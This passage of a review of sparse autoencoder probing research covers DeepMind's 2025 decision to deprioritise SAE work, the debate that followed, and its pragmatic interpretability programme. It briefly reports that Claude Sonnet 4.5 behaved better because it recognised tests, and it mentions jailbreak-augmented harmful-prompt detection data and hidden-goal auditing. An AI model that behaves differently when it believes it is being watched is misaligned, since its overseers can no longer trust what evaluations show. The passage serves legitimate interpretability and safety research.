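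Kantamneni and colleagues tried the conversion to zeros and ones in their own pooled experiment, and it made the SAE probes worse. This was not an exact replication, because they used maxima instead of sums and kept only 128 latents. The original results also depend on how one summarises them. Gallifant and colleagues prefer the full set of latents because it had the highest peak scores when they trained and tested across languages, but small sets of selected latents had higher F1 scores on average and varied less.

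Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, provide stronger evidence for SAEs. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and tested it on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat last-token probes on raw activations. The exception was film reviews when training data were scarce, where an SAE probe on the last token alone did better than the pooled one. They suspect the last token already contains most of the information about sentiment, so pooling mainly adds noise.

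Tillman and Mossing also tested what they call prompted probing. They added a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the last token of the question. This lets the language model combine the relevant information from the passage before the probe is applied. Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labelled examples, and with plenty of data it performed about as well as the SAE probes. Combining the two methods did not substantially improve performance. They suggest that max-pooling latents approximates the effect of the question by combining evidence from many tokens into one vector.

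Prompted probing requires the model to process the text a second time, so Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when that would take too much computation. But an attention-pooled probe on raw activations does not need a second pass either, and they did not include such a probe in their comparison. They also tested the probes on kinds of text missing from the training data, such as passages in other languages. In two of four such comparisons, the SAE probes generalised worse than last-token raw probes that had similar scores on text like the training data. They report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks.

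Differences in baselines may not explain the whole disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the Gallifant and Kantamneni groups both pooled their latents, so pooling alone cannot explain their different conclusions. The studies also differ in their tasks, latent selection and classifiers. To find out which of these matters, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose holding the model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning effort fixed while varying the rest.

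### A baseline with random latents

If an SAE probe does beat every probe on raw activations, the reason might still be that one of its many latents tracks the concept by chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. They made three versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay random and the encoder learns as usual.
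- In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. For each concept, such as a profession or a programming language, they kept only the latent with the largest mean difference between the classes and measured how accurately a probe on it classified new texts. Guessing would score 0.50. In their main comparison, an SAE with random parts scored 0.69 and a fully trained one scored 0.72. At an L0 of 225, the frozen-decoder version scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.65.

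The three versions are not equally good controls for a probing result. The soft-frozen SAE is far from random, because its constraint lets a decoder direction reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to its starting point, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The frozen-decoder version has a random decoder, but its encoder is trained, and a probe uses only the encoder's output.

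The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant control. Its best random latents scored 0.15 above guessing, compared with 0.20 for the trained SAE, so most of the single-latent improvement over guessing at this L0 doesn't require learning what the latents should detect. A researcher who finds that an SAE probe wins can run the same selection on a frozen-encoder SAE of equal width and L0, and credit the learned latents only with the difference in score.

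## Deciding what follows: Google DeepMind's 2025 decision and the replies

In March 2025, a month after the paper came out, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was moving away from basic research on SAEs. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings.) The announcement mattered because the team had trained Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs used for the paper's main results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which also reports a probing experiment of their own.

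### Detecting harmful intent

The team reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should help with some task people care about today. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests in user prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. They expected a probe on a few latents to pick up fewer spurious correlations than a dense probe. Even an SAE probe that nearly matched the baseline would have encouraged them, provided it worked in a clearly different way.

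The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) to some of the harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The team labeled prompts by the user's intent, so a prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

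This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The 3,850 OOD examples came from other datasets, including one of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. These examples used jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that were not in the training data.

On layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the dense linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD data. Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on several latents classified ordinary test prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on the OOD prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. It is unclear how many latents such a probe needs, because Smith and colleagues give about 20 in their summary but write elsewhere that five largely close the gap to the dense probe.

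The team wondered whether the problem was in their SAEs, which they had trained on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the chat model's replies. They trained new SAEs on chat data and also finetuned the old ones on it. The two approaches worked about equally well, but finetuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference.

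Max-pooling, which had helped SAE probes in Anthropic's experiment, gave only a small advantage here. The team suspects the model already gathers the information about harm at the marker that ends the user's turn, leaving little for pooling to add.

The most informative test used only dense probes. The team trained them on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations and measured how much worse they performed than dense probes trained on the original activations.

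| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on ordinary test data | Loss on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

These probes could use every latent, so the limit on $k$ cannot explain why they performed worse. They lacked only the reconstruction error. Leaving it out barely reduced performance on ordinary test prompts, but with the original SAE the reduction was about 27 times as large on OOD prompts. The team concluded that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent.

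### Two limits of the experiment

The dense probe scored so close to the maximum that no SAE probe could have beaten it by more than about 0.001. The experiment could therefore show that SAE probes fall short of a strong baseline, but it had almost no chance of showing that they are better. It also tested only one concept, and Smith and colleagues write that they cannot confidently extrapolate to all out-of-distribution settings.

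The team had also used SAEs to clean the data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the two datasets seemed to detect question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for questions. After finding this and other differences in formatting, the team standardised the prompts. The dense probe then trained on the cleaned data, and would presumably have generalised worse without the SAE's help.

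This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs as part of a whole workflow, though perhaps not by much. Kantamneni and colleagues had used an ordinary probe to find similar flaws in other datasets, and the DeepMind team thought this would probably have worked here too.

### Why the SAE probes might have failed

Smith and colleagues offer four candidate explanations and guess that the truth is a mixture:

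- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then give a sparse probe little to work with.
- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE's latents may represent the basic concepts too messily.
- The SAE may lack some of the necessary directions altogether, so the probe has to approximate them with the latents it has.
- Spurious patterns may have latents of their own, in which case a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

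Better SAEs could fix the second and third problems. The first might be a fundamental limit of the method, or it might only mean that people define "harmful" loosely, though that would make the dense probe's success surprising. A researcher could address the fourth by removing misleading latents, but the team had in effect already done this for both kinds of probe when it cleaned the data.

The losses on reconstructed activations suggest that the third explanation is at least part of the answer. They don't rule out the first, because a concept can be both complicated and partly missing from the SAE.

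### What the team decided

The team wrote that it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research (work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves) "for the moment" but would keep SAEs as one of its tools. It said that it did not think SAEs useless and was not committing to giving up on them, though it did "speculate" that the field had invested too much in them. Its plans included comparing models before and after training, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer.

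Smith and colleagues called their probing result disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction by itself. They cited three other negative results:

- **Probing:** Kantamneni and colleagues had found no consistent gain on 113 datasets.
- **Unlearning:** Farrell and colleagues (2024) had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models by suppressing SAE latents. Suppressing several latents at once removed knowledge of several topics, but the side effects were as large as those of an existing finetuning method, or larger.
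- **Steering:** Wu and colleagues (2025) had compared ways to make a model's output express a chosen concept. Simply prompting the model worked best, and SAEs were not competitive.

The team also listed known flaws in the SAEs themselves: absorption, weak activations that often don't fit a latent's apparent meaning, and poor sensitivity, meaning that a latent often stays inactive on texts that match its description.

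They acknowledged that any single failure might only mean that the task suited SAEs badly. But successes were rare, and they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard" to find compelling cases where SAEs beat the baselines. That is a reasonable argument for a team deciding how to spend its time, but a weaker one about what SAEs could do, because it depends on how well researchers had chosen their tasks.

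The studies were also not fully independent of each other. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the paper and the post, and Subhash and Josh worked on the paper under Nanda in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the post and the unlearning study. Wu and colleagues were a separate group, but they too used SAEs from Gemma Scope, so a weakness specific to that collection could have affected several of the results. The paper's repeat on Llama partly guards against this. The shared authors are less of a concern than the shared SAEs, because these researchers had good reason to hope for a positive result, and Subhash and Josh write that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

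### McGrath, Marks and Conmy reply

Several researchers debated the decision on X, and Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, copied the exchange into the post's comments. Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, objected that the purpose of such methods is to learn something new about a model, and that only unsupervised learning can do that. (Unsupervised methods look for structure in data without labels. SAEs are one example, whereas a probe needs someone to name the concept first.)

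Nanda replied that people had hoped SAEs would do more than find unexpected concepts. They had also wanted SAEs to represent each concept crisply and to break activations down completely. He thought SAEs were still promising for finding unexpected concepts, and said the team had tested the other two hopes.

Marks disagreed that sparse probing tests SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of its latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. He thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, the results count against interpretability in general in this setting, where he saw no strong reason to have expected it to help.

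His objection is strong against comparisons between sparse and dense probes, which make up most of the 2025 paper, but it doesn't apply to the test on reconstructed activations. A perfect SAE would leave no reconstruction error, so a dense probe would do as well on its output as on the original activations, yet the team measured a drop of 0.048 on OOD data. This is direct evidence that these SAEs do not break activations down completely.

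Nanda replied that OOD probing was not the only reason he had changed his mind, and that the team disagreed about how much weight it deserved. But he thought that if SAEs were to be justified by their usefulness, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with an SAE probe slightly worse than the baseline, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

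Marks then turned to what follows when a simple baseline matches or beats an SAE. He gave three recent examples:

- In an exercise where researchers had to discover a model's hidden goal, searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs.
- Linear probes had revealed spurious correlations that SAEs had found first.
- Researchers had used SAEs to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

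Marks wrote that such results make the SAE's earlier success less impressive, but also show that interpretability is useful for fewer tasks than people thought. He thought researchers should almost always draw the second conclusion when the winning baseline involves no interpretability. He counted a linear probe as such a baseline if researchers use it only to classify and never study the direction it learned. So he drew a broader negative conclusion from the probing results than the post did, but a milder one about SAEs.

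Conmy agreed with most of Marks's message. He said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly and that SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment. His assessment included the work Anthropic had published that day on cross-layer transcoders, a relative of SAEs. He called that work exciting but saw many "ifs" before it would contribute directly to safety.

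Marks also described a test he would consider fair, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use. He and his colleagues had used this approach on the biographies, removing latents related to gender. Unlike an ordinary probe, it needed no labelled examples that separated gender from profession. The "living room" experiment in the 2025 paper came close to this test, but a language model judged which latents were relevant. Removing the less relevant ones helped only a little.

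Marks thought most of interpretability's value lay in cases like this, where no available data isolate the behaviour of interest. One of his examples was distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer it thinks people believe. The two models give the same answer whenever people are right. A commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating suitable data as into interpretability. Experiments with complete labels, like those on the 113 datasets, can't settle this disagreement.

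### When the model's concept differs from the label

Another commenter on the post suggested that the SAE might have found a real concept that differs slightly from the human one. The commenter called it "schmarmful intent" and imagined that it had a correlation of 0.98 with the labels. A dense probe can fit the labels, whereas a sparse probe has to use the model's own concept and so fails where that concept and the labels differ. But someone trying to predict the model's behaviour needs to know the model's concept. The commenter proposed testing SAEs on predicting behaviour instead, such as whether the model will refuse a request.

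The experiment gives this some support, because the team kept the label "harmful" even when a jailbreak succeeded, so the label could differ from the model's own response. But a latent with a correlation of 0.98 would have separated the training data almost perfectly, and no single latent could fit that data. Either the model's concept is much further from the human one than that correlation implies, or the SAE had not captured it in a single latent.

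Nanda's answer to Marks covers this case too. He counted the gap against SAEs whether the explanation was that harmful intent "isn't a true concept" for the model or that the SAEs were poor, because either way the SAEs had not helped with the task. This is fair if the aim is to detect harmful prompts, but someone who wants to know how the model works could accept the first explanation without thinking less of SAEs.

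### From one method to a research programme

On December 1, 2025, the same team announced a much larger change. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. It would try simple methods first and develop complicated ones only where the simple ones fell short. Nanda presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

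The team used SAEs as its main cautionary example. It wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. It could not say what a lower but nonzero reconstruction error meant for anything people wanted to do. It learned much more from tasks such as OOD probing, and doubted it could have reached its decision with any confidence without them.

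Google DeepMind added a newer case from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers edited the model's activations, subtracting a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The DeepMind team said that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

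The team's view of SAEs had hardly changed since March. It still described them as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery and cited latents that show whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. It recommended building a dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for. In a footnote, it called the personal-information detector built for Rakuten an "interesting counterpoint", but noted that the SAE lost the comparison on English-only data.

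Three weeks later, the team announced Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models. This fits the March decision. The team had stopped prioritizing research on better SAEs, but it had said that SAEs were still worth keeping for exploring models, and outside researchers can't easily afford to train such a collection themselves.

### Criticism and defence since the decision

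Critics of interpretability soon cited the decision as evidence. In a passage quoted in the post *SAE vs. RepE*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, criticised Anthropic's focus on SAEs and pointed out that DeepMind had deprioritised them after disappointing results. He added that SAEs had lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Both statements are accurate, but the decision adds little evidence to the experiments behind it. The baseline in the harmful-intent experiment was also nearly perfect.

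In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga says the DeepMind post seems to have turned opinion against SAEs, and he considers the reaction an overcorrection. He concedes that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in activations and that they did not help in his own research. But he argues that they are the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a model uses, and that nobody can fully understand a model without finding those concepts. He suggests several untried improvements, such as using earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active. His argument supports more research on SAEs but doesn't change the evidence about how useful they are now.

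Other critics objected to the pragmatic programme as a whole. In the comments on Google DeepMind's December post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, whose uses are nearly impossible to predict. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after the DeepMind post, defended full understanding as a goal and pointed to progress on finding simpler circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by yogesh, complained that the programme commits neither to understanding the machine nor to improving the metric, and argued that researchers should choose one. The DeepMind team had anticipated some of these objections, writing that part of the field should keep doing basic science but that such work already attracts more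 researchers than its value warrants.

Work on SAEs continued elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson gave a preliminary report on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, and described SAEs as having become "a valuable tool".
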